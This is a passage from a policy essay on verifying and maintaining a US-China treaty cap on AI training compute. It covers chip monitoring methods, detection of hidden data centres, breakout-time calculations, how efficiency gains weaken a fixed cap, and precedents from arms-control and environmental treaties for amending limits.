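Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one may catch a violation that another misses. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments fully developed it. The layers that rely on people need little preparation. The equipment still has unsolved technical problems, and a determined state could probably get around it today.

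A power meter reveals few secrets, but different kinds of computation can draw similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could review the code once, while the chips are doing permitted work, and record the pattern of their power use, which later readings should match. The operator would have to show its code again whenever a change in its work altered the pattern, which for a busy AI company might be every few weeks.

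Network traffic is more informative because it can help distinguish training from answering users' questions. When many chips train a model together, they have to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, a full set is about 2 terabytes. An answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes of text. A network tap copies the traffic so that a secure computer can compare it with the job the operator declared. Baker and colleagues list that comparison among the unsolved research problems. The traffic can also contain a developer's model and data, so both states would have to trust the device completely.

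A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not enough data for several groups to train one model efficiently. A single group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors can check the cabling and watch it with cameras without seeing any code. The limit would hamper services that handle images or video, and new training methods might make it less effective. Still, it is probably the best available check on how chips are used, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment.

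The most direct check is to repeat part of a declared job. The developer provides its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors rerun a sample of the training steps from one saved copy to see whether they produce the next. Sensors can then show whether the confirmed jobs account for all the computing at the site. It is hard to find a computer that both states trust with the code and the model, since each would like to steal the other's.

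Engineers are still working on small versions of these systems. Amodo, the hardware company that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot system for repeating declared jobs. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by the blogger nacicankaya, reports that people at an August 2026 workshop were still deciding how to build small demonstrations of network taps and secure computers for analysing the data. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organizations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data. All three wanted the demonstration to work, so it is better evidence that the method can protect secrets than that it can catch a cheating government.

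#### Monitoring built into the hardware

Chips could also report their approximate location by answering a signal from a server whose position both states know. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is two to four years away.

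They favour monitoring use with a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box. The processor could log what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with, and engineers could fit it to existing chips. The proposal allows one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting. If the two states started at signature, they would finish between January 2029 and January 2030, at least six months after the cap took effect. Building the same functions into new chips would take longer, and it would then be more than a year before those chips made up most of the stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds these methods feasible in principle but at very different stages of development.

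In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, another group of researchers proposes avoiding most of this monitoring by changing the hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved ones. Some would have the model's parameters built into their circuits, so inspectors would not have to work out what those chips were doing. But the old chips would stay in use until the new ones replaced them, so the plan could do little for a cap that begins in July 2028.

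### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting hidden data centres the part of verification most likely to fail. Inspectors have to find chips that a government may be trying to conceal, whereas the other methods monitor chips that inspectors already know about.

Analysts can use satellite images to reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. They recognise them mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A site with 24,000 chips, which could reach the cap in four months, would draw roughly 24 to 34 megawatts, so analysts would have a good chance of noticing it if its owner did not try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out that a state was hiding a site of that size, or even one with 100,000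 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

They expect that further research could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a company, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for about 40 sites of 24,000 chips each. Most of those chips probably have innocent owners, but a government could not prove this to a suspicious rival without a register.

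A secret site also needs people to build, supply and run it, and one of them may talk. Governments can set up channels for whistleblowers in months, and these expose few secrets if they accept only reports about violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money may not be enough here, because an engineer who told a foreign government about a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence in either country. Article X of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore require the parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

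Intelligence agencies already monitor rival states and don't need their permission to do so. But a government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence must either reveal how it knows or ask others to take its word. The right to request a short-notice inspection would help, because inspectors could test the suspicion without learning its source.

The table compares the methods. The lead times follow Scher and Thiergart where they give an estimate, and the rest is a rough judgement.

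| Method | Does it work now? | Lead time | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip register | Yes | Under a year | Sites, capacity and owners |
| Tracking new chips | Yes, where factories cooperate | About a year | Orders and customers |
| Inspections and cameras | Yes | Under a year, or up to two with monitored entrances | Layout and equipment |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Nearly | About a year | Network layout, but no code |
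| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Only in part | Two years or more | Little from the sensors, but code and models when inspectors repeat a job |
| Network taps | No | Two years or more | Possibly models and data |
| Features built into chips | Only in part | Two to five years | Potentially everything the chip does |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Months | Whatever the staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Yes | None | The accuser's own sources |

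### Verifying restrictions on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well, because developers could still find more efficient methods under a training cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a later paper by Scher (2026), catalogues 28 measures that could help governments check such restrictions. It leaves open which research the restrictions would prohibit.

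Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because it can need little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100-class chips to develop, or around 10^21 operations, which is a hundred-thousandth of the cap. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to notice.

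Inspectors could also focus on the people with the skills to advance frontier AI, who Scher estimates number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, require them to register their research plans, or station auditors in their laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

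Software could read a laboratory's code and alert a human inspector only if it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also review the code for large training runs at declared sites and look for unfamiliar methods. These reviews would not stop secret research, but they would make its results harder to use in a large model.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff that their organization is obeying the rules are all ready to use now. Automated code review needs more development, because inspectors must be sure that the operator runs it every time and that nobody can fool it. Inspecting research plans and code also exposes more secrets than verifying a training cap, since the inspector learns most of what makes a developer competitive. Governments could misuse verification powers to suppress legitimate research or watch political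 opponents.

As AI systems take over research, there are fewer potential whistleblowers, and chips become the only input inspectors can look for. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for research restrictions too.

The example cap would be easier to verify without a ban on research. With a ban, either government could suspect the other of violations it could not prove, and the dispute could end a cap that was otherwise working. A more realistic start would be to require developers to show inspectors any new methods used in their largest declared runs.

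### Breakout time and the chance of detection

Breakout time is the time from a decision to break the limits to completion of the prohibited system. It is shortest when a state already has the chips, code and data, so that only the training remains. With 24,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 120 days:

10^26 ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.04 × 10^7 seconds

Suppose that monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the illegal run each month. Inspectors would achieve this if they visited a random fifth of sites every month, from a list that included the site of the run, and always recognized the violation when they visited it. The chance of missing the run for four months is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, so the chance of detecting it within four months is about 59 per cent.

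In the earlier test, deterring cheating on the cap required at least a 40 per cent chance of detection at signature, and at least 80 per cent once eighteen months of progress had raised the gain from cheating. The 80 per cent requirement is more relevant because the cap does not apply until those eighteen months are over. A 59 per cent chance meets the first requirement but falls well short of the second, and more chips widen the shortfall.

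| Chips | Time to reach the cap | Detection at 20% a month | Monthly chance needed for 0.4 | Monthly chance needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 4 months | 59% | 12% | 33% |
| 48,000 | 2 months | 36% | 23% | 55% |
| 96,000 | 1 month | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The calculation assumes the monthly chances are independent. But inspectors who overlook a site in March may overlook it in April for the same reason, so the chance of finding it within four months could be lower than calculated. The calculation also assumes a discovery on the last day is early enough. If the other state needs a month to confirm the finding and respond, only the first three months of searching count, and the chance falls to 49 per cent.

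A state that has to equip a site first gives inspectors longer to notice. If equipping it took two months and was as easy to detect as the training itself, the breakout time would be six months and the chance of detection 74 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is only an assumption, since nobody has tested a verification system of this kind against a government.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring would deter cheating during a complete pause in frontier development. In his model, monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a violation within a period of w months is

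1 − e^(−mw)

Here w is how long a state has to respond before a rival's cheating becomes decisive. In his illustration, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, a breakout that the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2, and a renewed race is worth 1. A state that breaks out therefore gains 0.7 if its rival does not respond in time and loses 1.5 if it does. Cooperating and breaking out are equally attractive when the chance of detection is 32 per cent.

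In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader has stopped. But both sides keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. Monitoring would have to become about twice as intensive over those two years to deter cheating equally well. At the costs Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The payoffs and costs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts.

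At 32 per cent, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 20 per cent, monitoring would have to produce findings about four times as often. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing needs this stronger protection, because its rival may miscalculate or take the risk.

### Using the interim period

Joint trials can begin as soon as the two states sign. A few hundred chips running a publicly available model contain no secrets, and the owners can volunteer them, so the trials need neither ratification nor a new law. Each side could install its sensors, check a list of declared jobs and try to find discrepancies planted by the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines the possibilities and limits of such cooperation.

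Joint verification trials have helped rescue a stalled arms treaty before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American governments delayed ratification because they doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

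For the example cap, the trials could take the first half of 2027. The governments would exchange baseline declarations by September, once each had a law requiring chip owners to register. If they began applying the cap provisionally in October, each would by then have figures to compare with its own intelligence. Delay makes the baseline harder to establish, because more chips arrive every month and records of old sales get lost.

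Inspectors could train over the following winter. Uppsala University (2026) found that in 95 per cent of two-party arms control treaties with inspections, the parties inspect each other, while treaties with many members often use an international body. The United States and China would probably also inspect each other, so they would not need to create an organization. They would need inspectors who understand data centres and whom their own security services trust, and most such people already have well-paid jobs.

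Eighteen months should be enough to set up verification. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The United States created an inspection agency the following month, and its staff practised at American bases before the treaty entered into force in June 1988. They began inspecting Soviet sites on 1 July. For the AI cap, first visits in spring 2028 would give both sides time to correct honest mistakes in their declarations before the limit applied. If one government had still not opened its sites by then, the other would have a good reason to withhold its ratification document.

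The two governments could use the planned channel for AI incidents to practise exchanging information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff. These staff could later handle notices of large training runs.

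### Should the cap wait for better verification?

A state that cannot check whether its rival is complying may fall behind without knowing it, or abandon the cap over a false suspicion. Both risks are good reasons to finish the baseline exchange and the first inspections before the cap takes effect.

They are weaker reasons to wait for monitoring hardware. On Scher and Thiergart's estimates, the wait would last until at least 2029, and it would probably be longer because little of the work has begun. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* found that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. So far the effort is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the work of a small group of engineers. During the wait, both states would keep acquiring chips, which would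 shorten the breakout time that the new hardware had to deal with.

Governments can fund verification research before they reach an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. If the research started now, some of the verification equipment could be ready close to July 2028.

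Even with better equipment, each government would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty rather than technical analysis. Inspections would have reassured the other side but also given it chances to spy. The same conflict exists in AI, where any measure that makes a state surer of its rival's compliance may also reveal more of the rival's secrets. More powerful AI tools would help inspectors detect violations, but would also help them infer things the treaty never meant them to learn.

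The treaty signed later in 1963 left out underground tests because checking for them required inspections, and the nuclear powers then moved most of their testing underground. A cap that covered only declared data centres could similarly shift training to undeclared ones. The example cap should therefore apply to every site from the start, even though inspectors will be able to check some much better than others.

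The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with simple verification methods and replaces them as better ones arrive. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow fewer visits. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-class chips outside a monitored facility. The example cap allows runs a hundred times larger than the draft does, so its negotiators could probably accept a higher chip threshold and inspect fewer places.

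In July 2028, inspectors will still be unable to confirm how some chips are being used. The owners of these chips could either accept slow links to other chips or switch their chips off, which a power meter can verify. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for a month would cost about $14 million, so owners would have a strong interest in helping to develop better ways to verify chip use.

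## Keeping a training limit meaningful while AI advances

More efficient training methods would make a cap of, for example, 10^26 FLOP restrict less every year, even if inspectors could measure every training run perfectly. The cap would already restrict less when it took effect than when it was signed.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Suppose that better methods make training r times as efficient each year. After t years, a cap of C lets a developer build a model that would have needed

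C × r^t

operations when the two states signed. If r is 3, the factor after eighteen months is 3^1.5, or about 5.2. A run of 10^26 FLOP in July 2028 would then produce a model that would have taken 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. To keep the best permitted model no more capable than it was at signature, the two states would have to divide the cap by the same factor.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Factor after 18 months | Cap that would hold capability steady |
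|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 | 14.7 | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 | 64 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 | 465 | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The threefold rate is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5 to 14 months, corresponds to gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

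The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is a model's training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer built in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

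The weak point is k, because the researchers had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two of the families imply gains of four- to fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates run from 1 to 50.

Published estimates range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The 60 in the table is the top of that range, and 16 is an intermediate value. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but his range includes estimates from researchers with no such aim.

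### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. The sixfold figure follows the most capable models at each date. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a gain of about ninefold when they instead followed the models that made the best use of their compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, and its pooled estimate works out at about 2.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks models can complete. That figure includes improvements made after the main round of training, but it depends on data from only two model families.

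Gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. If this is right, some of the measured progress happened because developers kept training larger models, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would slow such progress.

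For the example cap, a rate between 3 and 6 seems the best guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. But all these estimates are based on past progress, and AI systems that do research could speed up the search for better methods. Negotiators should therefore plan for a rate of about 6 and have a procedure that could handle a rate of 16.

A fixed cap still slows progress. The same report puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute each year, or about 164-fold over eighteen months. With compute fixed, the increase over the same eighteen months is about 15-fold. That may satisfy governments that want more time to prepare, but not those that want to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because the cap would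 only delay it.

### Compute that the cap may not count

After the main round of training, developers usually give a model further training, called post-training, on narrower skills such as solving mathematical problems or using software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds should include post-training. If the example cap left it out, a developer could use 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main round and as much again on post-training. The cap should therefore cover all training of a model over its lifetime.

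That rule needs an additional provision for models finished before July 2028, some of which will already exceed the cap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. The same proportion in the example would allow up to 10^25 FLOP of further training.

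Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Much of the small model's ability comes from compute that does not appear in its own total, which is one reason Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates. Under the example cap, developers could legally distill a 10^27 FLOP model from the interim period for years. The treaty could forbid this, but inspectors would have trouble telling model-written text from human-written text.

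A model can also perform better by working longer on each question, as "reasoning" models do. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce a token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^18 operations. This is a fifty-millionth of the cap, and a limit on training does not cover these operations. Barnett thinks governments may also have to monitor this use if it makes models dangerous. But if that takes a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors should already be monitoring those.

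### Reductions written into the treaty

The two states could agree at the start that the cap will fall on fixed dates. If it fell sixfold every year from signature, it would be 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 July 2028 and 1.1 × 10^24 a year later. Both legislatures would approve the whole schedule at once, and developers could plan for it. A government that wanted to stop a reduction would have to persuade the other one.

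The main weakness is that nobody knows the right rate. Suppose the schedule assumes sixfold progress but the real figure is threefold. In July 2028 the cap would allow only 35 per cent of the capability-adjusted compute that the two states intended, and a year later only 18 per cent, so pressure to leave the treaty would probably grow. If progress is sixteenfold, the cap would be 4.4 times too generous in July 2028 and 11.6 times too generous a year later, and the treaty would gradually stop mattering.

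A falling cap is also harder to verify. On the assumptions used earlier, inspectors have to account for 84 per cent of the chip time at a site with 50,000 chips to rule out one run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. For a cap of 6.8 × 10^24, they would have to account for almost 99 per cent. A secret site that needed 24,000 chips to reach the original cap in four months would need only about 1,600 to reach the lower one in that time. It would draw roughly 2 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts or so at which analysts can reliably pick out a data centre from satellite images. The two governments may therefore have to accept some growth in capability to keep a limit they can check.

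No schedule can keep up indefinitely. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a single H100-class chip running for twelve months could match today's 10^26 FLOP model after about five years. If it falls threefold a year, that would take about eight. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose are meant to slow this progress. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their draft, they would cover methods that dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread one training run across many places. An international body would review some of this research and prohibit the rest, but would not restrict narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The example cap has no such restrictions, so its negotiators should expect it to be useful for a few years at most without a major revision.

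### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once a model can do something specified, such as carry out most AI research without help. It doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, and it doesn't restrict large but harmless models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way, but they chose a compute limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

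A trigger therefore works only after a dangerous model exists, or at best partway through its training. It would help if an evaluator inside the laboratory tested the model at intervals during training, but the other state would have to trust the results. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score a lot. They also discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A government that wanted to keep its model could therefore argue that passing the test didn't prove the model was dangerous.

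Capability tests are a more promising basis for changing a compute cap. In the Scher draft, the international body tests models trained within the limits and uses the results to decide whether the limits are still low enough. If models of a permitted size became much more capable within a few months, the body could propose a lower cap.

Even so, the cap should not fall automatically whenever progress appears to accelerate, because it would often fall for no reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues used simulations to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

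### Changing a treaty without ratifying it again

Another approach is to agree on general aims first and add detailed rules later. The 1992 UN climate convention is a framework treaty of this kind, and the Kyoto Protocol was a later addition. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend that a framework treaty on AI list its planned protocols, with dates for negotiating them. This would suit subjects that the first treaty cannot yet settle, such as limits on run-time compute. But protocols are a poor way to update a number such as a compute cap, because each one normally needs its own ratification. Kyoto took seven years to enter into force. Even at threefold progress a year, a compute cap would weaken about 2,200-fold in that time.

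The Montreal Protocol has a quicker procedure for adjusting the reduction schedule of any chemical it already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment that each state has to ratify.

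The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. They adjusted the treaty to end production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, where it had originally required only a 50 per cent cut. The adjustment was in force by March 1991. An amendment adopted at the same meeting, which added other chemicals, did not enter into force until August 1992. In 1992 the parties made another adjustment, bringing the end date forward to 1996.

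These adjustments were easier to accept because manufacturers were finding substitutes, so each cut cost less than governments had feared. By contrast, each reduction in a training cap would bar AI developers from runs that were becoming more valuable.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, relies on tacit acceptance, which means that silence counts as consent. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment explicitly, and governments were so slow that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date after adoption unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound by the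 amendment.

Tacit acceptance removes delay, but countries can still oppose a change. In October 2025, after heavy American pressure, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to wait a year before deciding whether to charge ships for their emissions. The proposed rules would have taken effect by tacit acceptance, so opponents had good reason to stop them before adoption.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, is a closer case because it lets its parties change the lists of controlled chemicals without ratification. In 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the nerve agents known as Novichoks, one of which had been used in an attack in Salisbury that Britain blamed on Russia. Russia objected and made a counterproposal. The parties adopted a compromise by consensus, and it took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. At sixfold progress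 a year, a compute cap would weaken about 20-fold during a dispute of that length.

The United States and Russia were more cautious in New START. They set up a joint commission that could change technical details without ratification, but only if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, so it could not have lowered the ceiling on warheads. A training cap is the AI equivalent of that ceiling, so letting a commission change the cap without ratification would go further than New START did.

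### Proposals for changing AI thresholds

Scher and colleagues give this power to a technical body. Their draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, which some models had already exceeded when they wrote it. They chose this limit partly to allow for progress in methods. Developers could train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if they first gave the body their code and data and had written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The body could allow exceptions, for example for medical models or self-driving cars.

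An Executive Council oversees the technical body, which proposes changes to these thresholds. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Thirty days makes little difference when progress is gradual, since a sixfold yearly gain is only about 16 per cent a month. The emergency power is more useful after a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete as soon as developers learned of it.

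The draft also provides for a review conference every three years. Efficiency would rise 27-fold between conferences if it grew threefold a year, and 216-fold if it grew sixfold. The conferences can decide whether the agreement still serves its purpose, but the technical body would have to update the numbers between them.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a yearly conference in Geneva to review the thresholds. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise them as often as every couple of months, which is probably too fast for developers whose training runs last that long.

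Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that sets no fixed ceiling on training. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit them to tests during training and pass audits of their security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

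| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training is forbidden | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | When institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| When oversight begins | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | At a threshold the institutes set |
| Who changes the thresholds | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | The parties, and later an international agency | AI safety institutes |
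| Regular review | Every three years | At least once a year | Left to the institutes |

Better training methods weaken the conditional treaty less, because its threshold only determines which models are examined more closely. If the threshold is somewhat too low, developers face more tests than necessary but can still train. The institutes face the difficult judgement later, when they have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot yet certify a model as safe.

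The conditional treaty also requires more trust between governments. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on their own countries' models, and would have to accept one another's results. The United States and China would then each depend on the other's institute to report that a model developed there was dangerous. A compute limit is a cruder measure of danger, but each side has a better chance of checking it for itself. This gives the two rivals a strong reason to keep a fixed compute limit and use the conditional treaty's tests to help set it.

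### Consent and vetoes

A senator who voted for a cap of 10^26 FLOP might reasonably object if officials later reduced it to 10^24 without another vote. Companies would have built data centres under the higher cap, and voters could not vote out anyone responsible for lowering it. The problem is worse for other countries under the Scher draft, because the Executive Council can amend the agreement itself by consensus. A state that joined later could therefore face new obligations that its legislature had never seen.

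American courts have dealt with a version of this problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were not law it could enforce. The court thought treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because it would let an international body legislate for the United States. Congress had avoided much of this problem in 1990, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the parties sped up theirs, so that an American agency made the binding rule under a law Congress could repeal.

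Congress could do the same for AI and also set limits on the delegation. For example, the treaty could lower the cap sixfold a year by default and let a joint technical body choose any rate between threefold and sixteenfold. The cap on 1 July 2028 would be between 1.6 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and legislators would know both figures before they voted. Any rate outside the range would need their approval again. This gives up some flexibility, since a discovery as large as the transformer could require a bigger cut, but it answers most of the objection about consent.

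Vetoes are harder to deal with. Majority voting is useless between two states, and under tacit acceptance either one could block a change by objecting. The state that expects to gain more from new methods has a reason to object. It may also know of a discovery the other hasn't made, and its objection could be the first hint of that. In the Scher draft, either power could wait out a thirty-day emergency reduction and then start the run the reduction was meant to prevent.

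The most important choice is what happens to the cap when the two states disagree. If it stays fixed until both agree to lower it, either state can let it weaken by refusing. A cap that falls every year until both agree to stop is better for a limit meant to last, because neither state can halt the reductions alone. However, a government stuck with a cap it considers too strict may decide to leave the agreement. Letting either state pause one reduction for up to six months, with published reasons, would give it a less drastic option. If progress is sixfold a year, a six-month pause would weaken the cap by a factor of about 2.4.

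### What governments can restrict once a model exists

Limits on deployment cover models that training limits have missed, including any that developers rush to finish before July 2028. Miotti's draft would prohibit deploying, transferring, possessing and using models above its threshold, as well as developing them, though some of these bans would be easier to enforce than others.

While only the developer holds a model's weights, a government can restrict the model's use fairly well. It can order the company to withdraw the model from the public, serve only approved customers, or disable certain functions. Internal use needs a separate rule because a developer could use an unreleased model to find better training methods. Barnett considers this especially dangerous because the model could speed up research without any large new training run. An auditor inside the company could check what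 the model was doing, and monitoring its chips could provide some confirmation.

Possession is much harder to verify. Barnett reports that the weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in under fifteen minutes. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. A government could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. The same problem affects the earlier idea of locking away models trained after signature. Inspectors could confirm that one copy was under seal, but a state that expected to need the model would have a strong reason to keep another.

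Once anyone can download a model's weights, governments lose most of their control over it. They can still forbid companies from selling services based on the model and large cloud providers from hosting it. They can also limit large-scale further training, as the Scher draft does with its 10^23 FLOP rule. But they can't recall the copies, stop people from running them privately, or prevent users from removing the model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training.

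Chip monitoring does not solve this, because a model needs far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run it. The 16 H100-class chips that the Scher draft allows outside monitored facilities have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. To control private use of such a model, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters, which would cost far more and intrude more on ordinary research. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using the models already available, and focus on preventing the training of more dangerous ones.

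A ban on publishing the weights of models above the cap should therefore start at signature, while the limit on training can wait until inspectors are ready. The ban needs almost no inspection because the other side can easily see when weights are published. It would not stop theft or a secret transfer, and an American developer might challenge it in court as a restriction on speech. It would also restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese developers have published many of the strongest open models. Beijing would probably want something in return.

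## Designing withdrawal, suspension and relaxation clauses

Either state may eventually want to leave the example cap because it suspects cheating, because a third country is catching up, or because the danger has passed. The treaty's exit terms determine how quickly it can leave. Each side will study these terms before signing, since they show how long the other's promise is certain to last.

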